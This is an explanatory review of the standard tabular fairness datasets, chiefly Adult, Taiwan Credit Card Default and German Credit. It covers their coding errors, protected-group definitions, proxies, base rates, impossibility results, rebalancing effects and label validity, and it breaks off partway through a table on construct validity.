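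Software makes these mistakes easy to repeat. The data-sharing site OpenML (2014) replaced the foreign worker codes with "yes" and "no" according to the 1994 table, so its users see the wrong answers without seeing the codes. The R package fairml includes a ready-made gender column (RDocumentation, *German Credit Data*). Other R packages have adopted the correction, including rchallenge, whose manual page (R Documentation, *german*) cites Grömping's report.

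Using age avoids the problem, since the correction leaves that column unchanged. *CAFP* (2026) does this by comparing customers on either side of 25.

Fabris and colleagues call experiments that use the faulty sex variable "noisy at best", but such experiments still have some value for evaluating a method. Code A92 divides the customers into two groups, and an intervention that reduces the gap between them has reduced a real difference in the data. However, the groups have no clear social meaning, so a result about them cannot support any claim about how lenders treat women.

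### The three datasets compared

The sizes and class ratios below come from Le Quy and colleagues, whose ratio for Adult excludes rows with missing values. They list sex as a protected attribute for German Credit, but the table follows Grömping's correction.

| | Adult | Credit Card Default | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 48,842 people (45,222 without missing values) | 30,000 people | 1,000 loans |
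| Date | 1994 survey, mostly 1993 incomes | April to October 2005 | 1973 to 1975 |
| Place | United States | One bank in Taiwan | One bank in southern Germany |
| Label | Income above $50,000 | Default in the following month | Every instalment paid on time |
| Class ratio | 1 high earner to 3.03 others | 1 defaulter to 3.52 others | 2.33 good loans to 1 bad |
| Protected attributes | Sex, race, age | Sex, age, education, marital status | Age, foreign worker status (reversed in the 1994 code table); sex is not recoverable |

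## How sex, race and age are recorded

A column can serve as a protected attribute only if researchers know what its codes mean, which rules out sex in German Credit. Its categories must also match groups whose treatment people have reason to compare, and each group needs enough members for the chosen metric. In Adult, the demographic parity gap is calculated from everyone in each group, but the equal opportunity gap is calculated only from people earning more than $50,000, and some groups have very few of them.

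### The categories in Adult and the Taiwan data

Adult has two values for sex and five for race, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* lists as White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. These categories are dated because they combine Asian people with Pacific Islanders, which US official statistics no longer do, and allow only one race per person.

Adult also has no column for Hispanic origin, which US surveys record separately from race. Users cannot identify Hispanic people, even though extra effort went into including them in the survey. The native-country column shows who was born in Mexico or Cuba, but not who was born in the United States to a Mexican or Cuban family.

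Men make up about two thirds of Adult (32,650 of 48,842 people), well above their share of American workers at the time. The income filter may be part of the reason. If the survey recorded a couple's joint income under the husband, the wife had no adjusted gross income of her own, and the filter removed her. The relationship column is consistent with this explanation, with 19,716 husbands and only 2,331 wives. About 60% of the men are husbands and only 14% of the women are wives, so a gap between men and women in Adult is also, to a large extent, a gap between married and unmarried people.

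The Taiwan dataset has no column for race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the bank's customers fared differently by ethnic group. It has more women (18,112) than men (11,888), while Adult has more men. This difference can cause confusion when software chooses the groups. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGround, a package that prepares 44 tabular datasets for fairness experiments. When FairGround converts a dataset to binary form, it sorts people into a majority and a minority by default, so the minority would be women in Adult and men in the Taiwan data.

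### White and non-white

Researchers typically reduce Adult's race column to two values, according to Le Quy and colleagues, who do the same. After deleting rows with missing values, they count 38,903 white people (86%) and 6,319 non-white people. *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues, 2022) gives counts by race, sex and income that show who is in the non-white group.

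| Race | Men | Men above $50,000 | Women | Women above $50,000 | Share of both sexes above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 27,020 | 8,752 | 11,883 | 1,455 | 26% |
| Black | 2,144 | 408 | 2,084 | 126 | 13% |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 867 | 304 | 436 | 65 | 28% |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 269 | 39 | 166 | 14 | 12% |
| Other | 227 | 36 | 126 | 9 | 13% |
| All non-white | 3,507 | 787 | 2,812 | 214 | 16% |

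In Adult, Asian and Pacific Islander people are slightly more likely than white people to have high incomes, while the other three non-white groups are about half as likely. Merging all four groups gives a difference of 10.4 percentage points between white and non-white people, compared with 13.6 points between white and Black people.

The merged category can also make an intervention look more successful than it is. Suppose a classifier predicts every label in the cleaned data correctly, and an intervention then gives positive predictions to 657 more Asian and Pacific Islander people. White and non-white people now both have a positive rate of 26.2%, so the demographic parity gap is zero. But the rate for Black people stays at 12.6%, which the two-group result doesn't show.

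Some researchers merge groups to avoid small samples. *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) combines Adult's Black, Asian-Pac-Islander and Amer-Indian-Eskimo categories with Other so that every combination of race, sex, age and marital status has enough people. It then repeatedly draws 100 people from each combination.

Some groups in Adult are too small to measure a model's true positive rate precisely. The dataset has only 14 high-earning women recorded as American Indian and nine recorded as "Other". A random test set with 20% of the rows would contain about three women from the first group and two from the second. With two people, the true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

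Adding age makes the groups even smaller. The subgroups in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) include 10 men of "Other" race in their sixties in Adult and 12 women in their seventies in the Taiwan data.

### Where to cut age

Age is a number in all three datasets, so researchers have to choose the groups themselves. For Adult, Le Quy and colleagues follow earlier work and compare the 35,066 people aged 25 to 60 with the 10,156 who are younger or older. The second group combines teenagers with people in their eighties, two very different populations in which few people earn more than $50,000. If an intervention narrows the gap between the two groups, researchers can't tell from that result whether it helped the young, the old or both.

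Studies using German Credit usually divide customers into 190 aged 25 or under and 810 who are older. Of the younger group, 42.1% are bad risks, compared with 27.2% of the older group. This split puts customers aged 26 and 75 in the same group, so it cannot show whether the elderly are at a disadvantage.

The two cuts also put 25-year-olds in the group with worse outcomes in German Credit but in the group with better outcomes in Adult. Other papers divide Adult into four age bands, with different boundaries. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* starts new bands at about 18, 40 and 65, while *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses 25, 45 and 65. It therefore helps to check the cut-offs before comparing two results about "age".

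### Why deleting the column does not remove the information

A proxy is a column, or a combination of columns, that carries information about a protected attribute. The clearest example in Adult is the relationship column, where the values Husband and Wife almost always reveal a person's sex. These two values cover 22,047 people, or 45% of the dataset. A classifier trained without the sex column can still learn to give higher scores to husbands, almost all of whom are men.

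Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on Adult with and without the sex column. Removing the column barely changed accuracy or disparate impact, which is the share of women with a positive prediction divided by the same share for men.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues tried something similar with a neural network already trained on race and sex. They hid both columns in the test data and compared true positive rates across the ten combinations of race and sex. The difference between the highest and lowest rates fell only from 0.46 to 0.40.

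Deleting a sensitive column and its obvious proxy may still leave a model with other proxies. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes an income classifier trained on Adult that used relationship as a strong proxy for marital status. After retraining without the relationship column, the model's predictions had little association with marital status overall. But one part of the new model was still a fairly strong proxy. It picked out people of one sex who were 31 or younger and had capital losses of no more than $1,882.50. None of these three columns is an obvious substitute for marital status.

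Le Quy and colleagues warn that removing every feature correlated with sex might drastically reduce the data's usefulness. Hours worked per week, for example, differ between men and women in Adult and help predict income. Researchers who keep sex out of the model still need the column afterwards to calculate any gap between men and women.

The strength of the proxies also affects how well interventions work. *Bias Begins with Data* ran seven interventions on FairGround's datasets and tried to predict the results from each dataset's properties. How well the other columns predict the protected attribute was influential for all seven. This is a reason for caution about results on Adult, because its relationship column makes sex unusually easy to infer and the Taiwan dataset has no column like it.

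### How researchers use the columns

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, studied how researchers handle protected attributes. They started from the survey by Fabris and colleagues and selected 142 publications that used tabular data for fair classification, covering 36 datasets. Simson and colleagues counted each use of a dataset in a publication as one experiment, for a total of 280. For each experiment, they and two assistants searched the paper, its appendices and any published code for the label, the features and the protected attributes.

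Human rights declarations and anti-discrimination laws protect other traits besides sex, race and age. None of the 36 datasets records religion, belief or political opinion. Three record disability or health conditions, but no experiment used them as protected attributes. Socioeconomic status is available more often, but researchers seldom use it this way, perhaps partly because many models treat wealth or income as a feature or as the thing to predict, as in Adult.

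Race would be a poor substitute for religion in measuring anti-Muslim discrimination because, as Simson and colleagues point out, the US government has classified Middle Eastern and North African people as white. In Adult, these people are probably part of the white majority.

Simson and colleagues looked most closely at dropped and merged groups in COMPAS, whose race column has six categories. Of the 69 publications that used COMPAS, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct what the researchers had done.

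| Treatment of race in COMPAS | Publications |
|---|---|
| Deleted people from some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all six categories | 1 |

Of the 59 publications, 53 kept only two racial groups. Most often, researchers kept African-American and Caucasian defendants and deleted everyone else. Only the one publication that kept all the data treated Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

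Many papers also describe their experiments incompletely. Of the 262 experiments with a prediction task, 23 did not give enough information to identify the protected attributes, and 41 did not give enough to identify the label. For half of the 262, readers would have to guess which features the model used or could not tell at all. Only 39% of the 280 experiments had source code available. Even well-documented work can contain mistakes, such as extracting sex from German Credit, which 10 of the 22 publications that used the dataset reported doing.

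To test whether these choices affect results, Simson and colleagues used Bank Marketing, a dataset of telephone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell term deposits. Nine papers had used it in seven different ways. Between them, they used two versions of the file, treated age, job or marital status as protected, and divided age in three ways.

The team recreated all seven set-ups. In each, they trained 13 models, averaged the results over ten random splits, and ranked the models by predictive performance and by their equalized odds gap. They compared the rankings between set-ups using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.75 for performance and 0.04 for fairness. In one comparison, the second-fairest model under one set-up was the second-least fair under another.

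The 0.04 does not measure the effect of data cleaning alone, because some of the set-ups protect different attributes, and the fairest model by age need not be the fairest by marital status. Changing only the age cut-offs would be a better test of that choice. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable than rankings by equalized odds. Simson and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, since demographic parity uses everyone in the test set and true positive rates use only the people with a positive label.

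Most of the 13 models were not designed to be fair, so the team repeated the exercise with a set of mainly fairness-aware algorithms from an earlier study. The rankings were again unstable. Papers that use the same dataset can thus recommend different methods because they defined the protected groups differently.

The main study covers publications up to 2021, but a check of papers from two major conferences in 2023 found similar practices. Adult was still the most used dataset, with 13 uses. Folktables, the collection of newer census tasks that includes ACSIncome, was second with ten. A few experiments used disability, property or sexual orientation, but none used religion.

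### The practical case for two groups

Researchers reduce a column to two groups because many interventions cannot handle more, and because very small groups are impossible to measure well.

The first reason is accurate for much of the standard software. *Bias Begins with Data* had to convert all its datasets to binary form to meet the input requirements of its seven interventions. Le Quy and colleagues note that most methods can handle only one protected attribute.

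Some methods can handle many groups. Kokhlikyan and colleagues built one for combinations of race and sex. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, published in November 2026, works with about 228 overlapping groups in Adult, formed from race, sex, age band and whether a person was born in the United States. A Black woman under 25 belongs to several of these groups, including Black people, women, and Black women.

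Even if an intervention uses only two groups, white and non-white, to train a model, a researcher can still report the model's results for all five of Adult's race categories. This only requires adding some rows to a table, and it would reveal the problem in the example with 657 extra positive predictions.

The second, stronger reason is that statistical tests cannot detect a disadvantage in very small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* calculates how large a group must be for a test to detect a disadvantage in its rate of positive predictions. If a model gives negative predictions to 90% of all people, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them get negative predictions. No test of this kind could detect a disadvantage for the 10 men of "Other" race in their sixties, whatever the model predicted for them.

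Small groups are also a problem for methods designed to handle many groups. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report that their method halved the difference between the highest and lowest true positive rates on Adult, from 0.46 to 0.23, while accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.80. But a few people in the smallest groups could easily determine the highest or lowest rate. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* trains on only 4,522 people and includes groups with as few as two members. Nobody can reliably measure how an algorithm treats groups that small, even if it can take them into account during training.

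Small samples do not justify merging all the non-white groups in Adult. After cleaning, the dataset has 4,228 Black people and 1,303 Asian and Pacific Islander people. Each group is larger than the whole of German Credit, whose 1,000 loans researchers consider enough for experiments.

Merging all non-white people into one group provides little evidence about American Indian people or the "Other" category, because two thirds of the merged group are Black. Simson and colleagues accept that there is "no easy way around" unstable results for small groups, and recommend reporting the uncertainty instead of deleting or merging people. For Adult, a sensible compromise would be to report separate results for the larger groups and give counts for the others, with a warning that these groups are too small for firm conclusions.

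## Class imbalance and unequal base rates

A dataset has class imbalance when one label is much more common than the other. This is different from unequal group sizes, such as twice as many men as women, and from unequal base rates, where the positive label is more common in one group than in another. The table gives all three properties for the standard datasets. The counts for Adult come from Kokhlikyan and colleagues and exclude incomplete rows, and the counts for the other datasets come from Le Quy and colleagues.

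| | Adult, by sex | Credit Card Default, by sex | German Credit, by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label | Income above $50,000 | Default | Good loan |
| Share with positive label | 24.8% | 22.1% | 70.0% |
| Group sizes | 67.5% men, 32.5% women | 39.6% men, 60.4% women | 19% aged 25 or under, 81% older |
| Base rates | Men 31.2%, women 11.4% | Men 24.2%, women 20.8% | 25 or under 57.9%, older 72.8% |
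| Base rate gap, before rounding | 19.9 points | 3.4 points | 14.9 points |

Credit Card Default has slightly more class imbalance than Adult, but its base rate gap between the sexes is only about a sixth as large. Including Adult's incomplete rows makes little difference to its gap. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) includes them and reports base rates of 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women, a gap of 19.5 points.

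Correcting one of these properties does not correct the others. If a researcher randomly deleted half the men in Adult, the two groups would be about the same size, but 31% of the men and 11% of the women would still be high earners. If the researcher instead deleted about two thirds of the low earners to make the two labels equally common, the base rates would rise to 58% for men and 28% for women. The gap would grow from 20 points to 30.

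### Giving everyone the same prediction

The simplest classifier ignores the features and gives everyone the more common label. The cleaned Adult data has 3.03 low earners for every high earner, so this classifier is right 75.2% of the time. The Taiwan data has 3.52 paying customers for every defaulter, so its accuracy there is 77.9%. It satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds on both datasets because nobody gets a positive prediction.

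Accuracy on these datasets is therefore easier to interpret as improvement over this baseline. In Li and colleagues' comparison on Adult, the equalized odds adjustment reduced accuracy by 2.3 points, from 84.9% to 82.6%. The classifiers had been less than ten points more accurate than the baseline, so the adjustment removed about a quarter of their advantage.

An intervention can also shrink a gap just by moving a model closer to the baseline. Randomly changing half of a classifier's positive predictions to negative halves the positive rate, true positive rate and false positive rate in each group. The gaps between groups halve too, although nobody has gained anything. Readers can spot this if a paper reports each group's rates as well as the gap.

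The majority-class baseline has opposite consequences in the two datasets, because a positive label is favourable in Adult and unfavourable in the Taiwan data. If its predictions decided who got a loan, everyone in Adult would be rejected and everyone in the Taiwan data would be approved. A group's true positive rate is the share of its high earners that the model identifies in Adult, but the share of its defaulters in the Taiwan data.

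Li and colleagues swap the positive and negative labels in the Taiwan data. This does not change the size of the demographic parity gap, or of an equalized odds gap that combines both error rates. But the equal opportunity gap then equals the old gap in false positive rates in size, so two papers can report different equal opportunity gaps for identical predictions.

### The gap that perfect prediction leaves

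A model that predicted every label correctly would have a demographic parity gap equal to the base rate gap. Between the sexes, that gap is 19.9 points in Adult and 3.4 points in Taiwan. Ordinary classifiers come fairly close. Before any intervention, Li and colleagues' classifiers had gaps of 18.1 points in Adult and 2.1 points in Taiwan.

An 18-point gap on Adult is therefore not evidence that the model added a disparity of its own. The predictions may still be unfair, because the difference in the labels may itself result from unfair treatment.

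The minimum number of wrong predictions needed to bring the gap to zero depends on group sizes as well as base rates. In Adult, a classifier makes the fewest errors by predicting every man's label correctly and giving wrong positive predictions to 2,923 women, which raises the women's positive prediction rate from 11.4% to the men's 31.2%. These errors affect 6.5% of the dataset, so no classifier with a gap of zero can be more than 93.5% accurate. In Taiwan, the classifier only has to wrongly predict that about 404 men who default will not, and the accuracy limit is about 98.7%.

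These figures show that demographic parity is far more demanding on Adult than on the Taiwan data. They cannot be used to predict how much an intervention will reduce accuracy, because real classifiers are well below both limits.

### How base rates constrain error rates

Unequal base rates also cause conflicts between metrics based on errors. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) explained why, in response to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

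Chouldechova showed that these two findings are connected. The link is an identity that involves precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive predictions that are correct. It takes only a few lines to derive:

- A group of n people with base rate p has n·p people with the positive label.
- The model finds a share of them equal to its true positive rate (TPR), which gives n·p·TPR correct positive predictions.
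- For each correct positive prediction there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is n·p·TPR·(1 − PPV)/PPV.
- Dividing by the n·(1 − p) people with the negative label gives the false positive rate (FPR).

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, only the term p/(1 − p) can differ, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose a model has a precision of 0.65 and a true positive rate of 0.4 for both sexes. The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each group.

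| Per 1,000 people | Adult men | Adult women | Taiwan men | Taiwan women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label | 312 | 114 | 242 | 208 |
| Correct positive predictions | 125 | 45 | 97 | 83 |
| Wrong positive predictions | 67 | 24 | 52 | 45 |
| Negative label | 688 | 886 | 758 | 792 |
| False positive rate | 9.8% | 2.8% | 6.9% | 5.7% |

Men have a higher false positive rate than women in both datasets, by 7.0 points in Adult and 1.2 points in Taiwan. The higher rate favors men in Adult, where a false positive classifies a low earner as a high earner, but disadvantages them in Taiwan, where it predicts that a reliable borrower will default.

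By the same identity, equal error rates can produce unequal precision when base rates differ. Suppose an intervention achieves equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 7% for both sexes. In the Taiwan data, precision would be 65% for men and 60% for women. In Adult, it would be 72% for men and 42% for women, so most positive predictions for women would be wrong. A paper that reports only equalized odds would not show this difference.

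### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova showed that when two groups have different base rates, a yes-or-no classifier cannot have equal precision, true positive rates and false positive rates across them unless it makes no wrong positive predictions or no correct ones. For COMPAS, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a rating with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal true positive or false positive rates.

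Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. They considered calibration within groups and two further conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: people with the positive label have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people with the negative label have the same average score in both groups.

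They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every label perfectly. The reason is simple. Let a be the average score of people with the positive label and b the average score of people with the negative label. The balance conditions make a and b the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p:

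p·a + (1 − p)·b = p

Rearranging gives (1 − p)·b = p·(1 − a). If a is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The only alternative is a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction.

The theorem does not depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it applies to human judges and loan officers as well as to algorithms. It assumes that the recorded labels are correct. It does not determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation.

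A score cannot even come close to meeting all three conditions unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. But the theorem does not define how close a score must come. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) found that many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible criteria if small differences are allowed.

The worked example suggests that this depends heavily on the dataset. A researcher who tolerates differences of up to five points would accept the Taiwan model, with its gap of 1.2 points, on all three measures, but would reject the Adult model. The impossibility results therefore seriously constrain experiments that compare the sexes in Adult, but only slightly constrain those that use the Taiwan data.

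### Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

Some authors deny that a gap in false positive rates is a sign of unfairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) uses height as an example. Men are taller than women on average, so a calibrated tool for identifying tall people will have a higher false positive rate for men. Yet a man with a given score is no more likely to be a false positive than a woman with the same score. The rate is higher for men because its denominator is the number of men who are not tall, which is relatively small.

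*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes the related objection that a group's false positive rate can change without any change in how the model treats its members. Adult illustrates this well because its creators removed people with almost no taxable income. Suppose 500 such women were added to the 1,000 in the worked example, and the model correctly labelled them all as low earners. There would still be 24 false positives, but the women's false positive rate would fall from 2.8% to 1.8%.

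Kleinberg and colleagues explain why people still care about false positive rates. If people with the negative label get higher scores in one group than in the other, they have done nothing to deserve the difference. A reliable customer in Taiwan who is more likely to be flagged because he is a man has a reasonable complaint, even if the flags are equally accurate for both sexes. The critics' examples do not refute this complaint, but they are a good reason not to treat a gap in false positive rates as proof that a model is biased.

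### The accounting identity

The impossibility theorem establishes that some unfairness must remain when base rates differ, but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact amount. They assume that the score is globally calibrated, which means that 30% of all people with a score of 0.3 have the positive label, though the figure may differ between groups. For any such score, they prove that

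δ_B + δ_C = MSE · [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)]

The terms have the following meanings:

- δ_B is imbalance, the difference in average score between members of the two groups who have the same label.
- δ_C is miscalibration, the difference in outcomes between members of the two groups who have the same score.
- MSE is the mean squared error of the score, so it is lower for more accurate models.
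- The bracket compares the share of group 1 among people with the positive label with its share among everyone else.

δ_B and δ_C are weighted sums in which a label or score counts more if many people from both groups have it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". A model can move unfairness from one term to the other, but the total depends only on the model's accuracy and the data.

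Women make up 14.9% of the high earners in Adult and 38.3% of everyone else, a difference of 23.4 points. In the Taiwan credit card data, women make up 56.7% of defaulters and 61.4% of other customers, a difference of 4.7 points. For the same mean squared error, Adult's budget is therefore about five times as large as the Taiwan data's.

Suppose the error is 0.1 on both datasets, the scores are calibrated within each sex, and the imbalance is the same for both labels. On a scale from 0 to 100, women in Adult would score about 11 points lower on average than men with the same label. In the Taiwan data, the difference would be about 2 points.

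Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and Bank Marketing. They trained four types of model with more and more features, and recalibrated each one so that the assumption would hold. As the models became more accurate, the total unfairness fell almost exactly as the identity predicts. They then tried interventions from the Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 toolkits. Methods that reduced either imbalance or miscalibration tended to increase the other and to reduce accuracy, which increased the total unfairness.

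Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements than rivals. This is true of the total, but someone may have good reason to care more about one part of it. A lender who wants equal treatment for reliable customers, for example, might accept a larger total in exchange for less imbalance. The total is also net, so unfairness towards women can cancel out unfairness towards men, and the separate gaps can be larger than the total. Like the impossibility theorem, the identity assumes that the labels are correct.

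The identity also shows the problem with giving everyone the same prediction. If everyone in Adult gets a score of 0.248, the overall base rate, the score is globally calibrated and perfectly balanced, but 31% of the men and 11% of the women are high earners. All the unfairness is in the miscalibration term, and the budget is as large as it can be because no globally calibrated score is less accurate than this one.

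### The $50,000 cut-off

Adult's class imbalance and base rates depend on its $50,000 income threshold. According to Ding and colleagues, the median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile. It was at the 88th percentile for Black people and the 89th for women, so the large majority of Black people and women in the dataset are labeled as earning $50,000 or less.

This made a standard logistic regression model more accurate for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than overall (85%). Ding and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since models often perform worse for historically disadvantaged groups.

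The model's higher accuracy for women mostly reflects how few of them earn more than $50,000. Labelling every woman a low earner would already be right about 89% of the time, and the model improves on this by only about four points. Its accuracy for men is roughly 81%, about twelve points better than labelling every man a low earner. A researcher who compared accuracy alone could wrongly conclude that the model is better at predicting women's incomes.

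Ding and colleagues tested how much the cut-off matters using their reconstruction of Adult, which records incomes in dollars. They created versions with cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained a gradient boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, on each version. Accuracy, the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap all varied substantially with the cut-off.

They then applied one intervention from each stage: Zemel and colleagues' fair representations, Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach, and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. The results differed from those at $50,000 in several ways:

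- Eliminating the demographic parity or equal opportunity gap cost much more accuracy near $25,000 than near $50,000.
- When the reductions approach enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity violation rose steadily with the cut-off.
- At high cut-offs, so few people had the positive label that the confidence intervals for the equal opportunity gap became very wide, making it hard to compare methods.

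The larger loss of accuracy near $25,000 is probably a result of class balance. About half the people have each label there, so giving everyone the same prediction is only about 50% accurate, and a useful model has much more accuracy to lose. At $50,000, a model can make few positive predictions for either sex and still be right three quarters of the time. An intervention that reduces accuracy only slightly on Adult might therefore reduce it much more on the same people with a different cut-off.

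ACSIncome, the replacement for Adult, keeps the $50,000 cut-off, but its classes are closer in size because incomes had risen by 2018. Giving everyone the same label is 63.1% accurate on the 2018 data, compared with 79.7% for gradient boosted trees. This gap is wider than Adult's, which makes it easier to measure how much accuracy an intervention loses. Ding and colleagues also provide versions with other cut-offs.

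### Which metrics are sensitive to class imbalance

Moving the cut-off changes class imbalance and base rates together, so Ding and colleagues' experiment cannot separate their effects. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) varied class imbalance while keeping base rates equal for men and women. They drew samples of about 1,100 people from Adult, with the share of high earners ranging from 1% to 99% across samples, and trained six types of classifier on each sample, with 50 random splits.

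The demographic parity gap remained fairly stable, but the equal opportunity gap became erratic when high earners were rare, and the precision gap was even less stable. If only 1% of 1,100 people are high earners, a test set with a third of the sample contains about four of them.

Rare labels can also make a model look perfectly fair by chance. If a test set has one high-earning man and one high-earning woman, the true positive rate for each sex is either 0% or 100%, and two of the four possible results show no gap. Brzezinski and colleagues listed all 553,270,671 ways to divide 56 people by group, label and prediction. An equal opportunity gap of exactly zero was much more common when few people had the positive label. The share of positive labels barely affected the probability of a zero demographic parity gap.

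This analysis treats every possible result as equally likely, including results from classifiers that are nearly always wrong. Because it uses only 56 people, it also exaggerates how often a gap is exactly zero, as Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment on Adult is better evidence about real classifiers. Its most erratic results came from samples with far more class imbalance than Adult or the Taiwan data, so for comparisons between men and women on the full datasets, class imbalance by itself is a smaller problem than unequal base rates.

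### What rebalancing does to the scores

Many researchers try to correct class imbalance before training a model. Random undersampling deletes records with the more common label, and random oversampling duplicates records with the rarer one. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique) creates artificial records by picking points between real records with the rarer label.

All three methods make the rarer label look more common than it is, so a model trained on the new data tends to overestimate its probability. If a researcher balances the classes by random undersampling or oversampling, the expected change is

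new odds = true odds · (1 − p)/p

where p is the original share of the rarer label. In Adult, this multiplies the odds by about 3. A person with a 10% chance of being a high earner gets a score of about 25%, and a person with a 25% chance gets about 50%.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, observed this shift in a study of ovarian cancer. About 19% of the patients in their training data had malignant tumours, a class imbalance similar to those in Adult and the Taiwan data. The formula predicts that balancing the classes will raise the logarithm of the odds by 1.44. The logistic regression models trained on rebalanced data overestimated it by 1.32 to 1.50.

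Rebalancing did not make the models better at distinguishing patients with malignant tumours from those without. It helped them find more of the malignant tumours, but so did lowering the cut-off for a positive prediction. Without rebalancing, logistic regression found 31% of the malignant tumours at the usual cut-off of 0.5. Either rebalancing the data or lowering the cut-off to 0.192 raised this to between 69% and 75%, with a similar increase in false alarms.

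In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) found similar results on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. Rebalancing did not systematically improve the ranking of patients by risk, and it generally made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) included Adult and German Credit in a similar study of random forests and gradient boosting. The table gives the expected calibration error, the average difference between the predicted probability and the actual share of positive labels across ten score ranges.

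| Dataset | No rebalancing | SMOTE | Undersampling | SMOTE, then recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.011 |
| German Credit | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.181 | 0.043 |

Undersampling increased the error on Adult more than fivefold, while SMOTE hardly changed it. In the ovarian cancer study, by contrast, SMOTE was almost as harmful as undersampling. The type of model may explain the difference, since that study used logistic regression and Liu used ensembles of decision trees.

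The evidence on whether recalibration can undo the damage is also mixed. Recalibration adjusts a trained model's scores to match the outcomes of people left out of the training data. In Liu's experiments, it reduced the error below its original level. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on SMOTE, cites simulations in which recalibration did not always work. None of the papers in the review's collection that proposed new methods had measured calibration.

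Rebalancing the classes can change fairness results even when it ignores the protected attribute. Suppose a model for Adult uses only the sex column. Trained on the original data, it gives every man a score of 0.31 and every woman a score of 0.11. Both are below 0.5, so everyone gets a negative prediction and the demographic parity gap is zero. Training on balanced classes raises the scores to 0.58 and 0.28. Every man then gets a positive prediction and every woman still gets a negative one, so the gap rises to 100 percentage points. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25 on the original scores would have the same effect.

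## What the labels measure and whose outcomes are missing

The impossibility results and the accounting identity assume that every recorded label is correct. Claims about lending or hiring need this assumption too, and several more. Suppose a model has no equal opportunity gap between men and women on one of the standard datasets. To conclude that decisions based on the model would be fair to women, one has to accept that:

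- the label measures what the decision should depend on
- any errors in the label affect men and women equally
- the decision-maker's other policies did not create the difference in outcomes
- the people in the dataset resemble the people who will face the decision
- the decisions will follow the model's predictions.

Adult has the most trouble with what its label measures, and the credit datasets with the people they leave out.

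### High income as a sign of being qualified

Construct validity is how well a recorded variable measures what people take it to stand for. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea from the social sciences to algorithmic fairness. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's socioeconomic status, so researchers always have to make assumptions to infer it from what they can record. In one of their examples, using income to measure socioeconomic status ranks a wealthy artist with low earnings too low.

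Adult's labels record whether a person had a high income, not a decision by an employer or lender. Anyone who uses them as evidence about hiring has to treat a high income as meaning "hired" or "qualified". It can't mean "hired", because most people with low incomes in Adult also had jobs.

"Qualified" is more plausible. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. The table applies their questions to Adult, which they do not discuss.

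| Aspect | Question | High income in Adult as a measure of being qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Partly, since skilled jobs tend to pay more |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, it also depends on hours worked, capital gains and perhaps a spouse's income |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures? | Unknown, since Adult has no test scores or performance ratings |
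| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up other constructs? | Probably, including how employers treat women |
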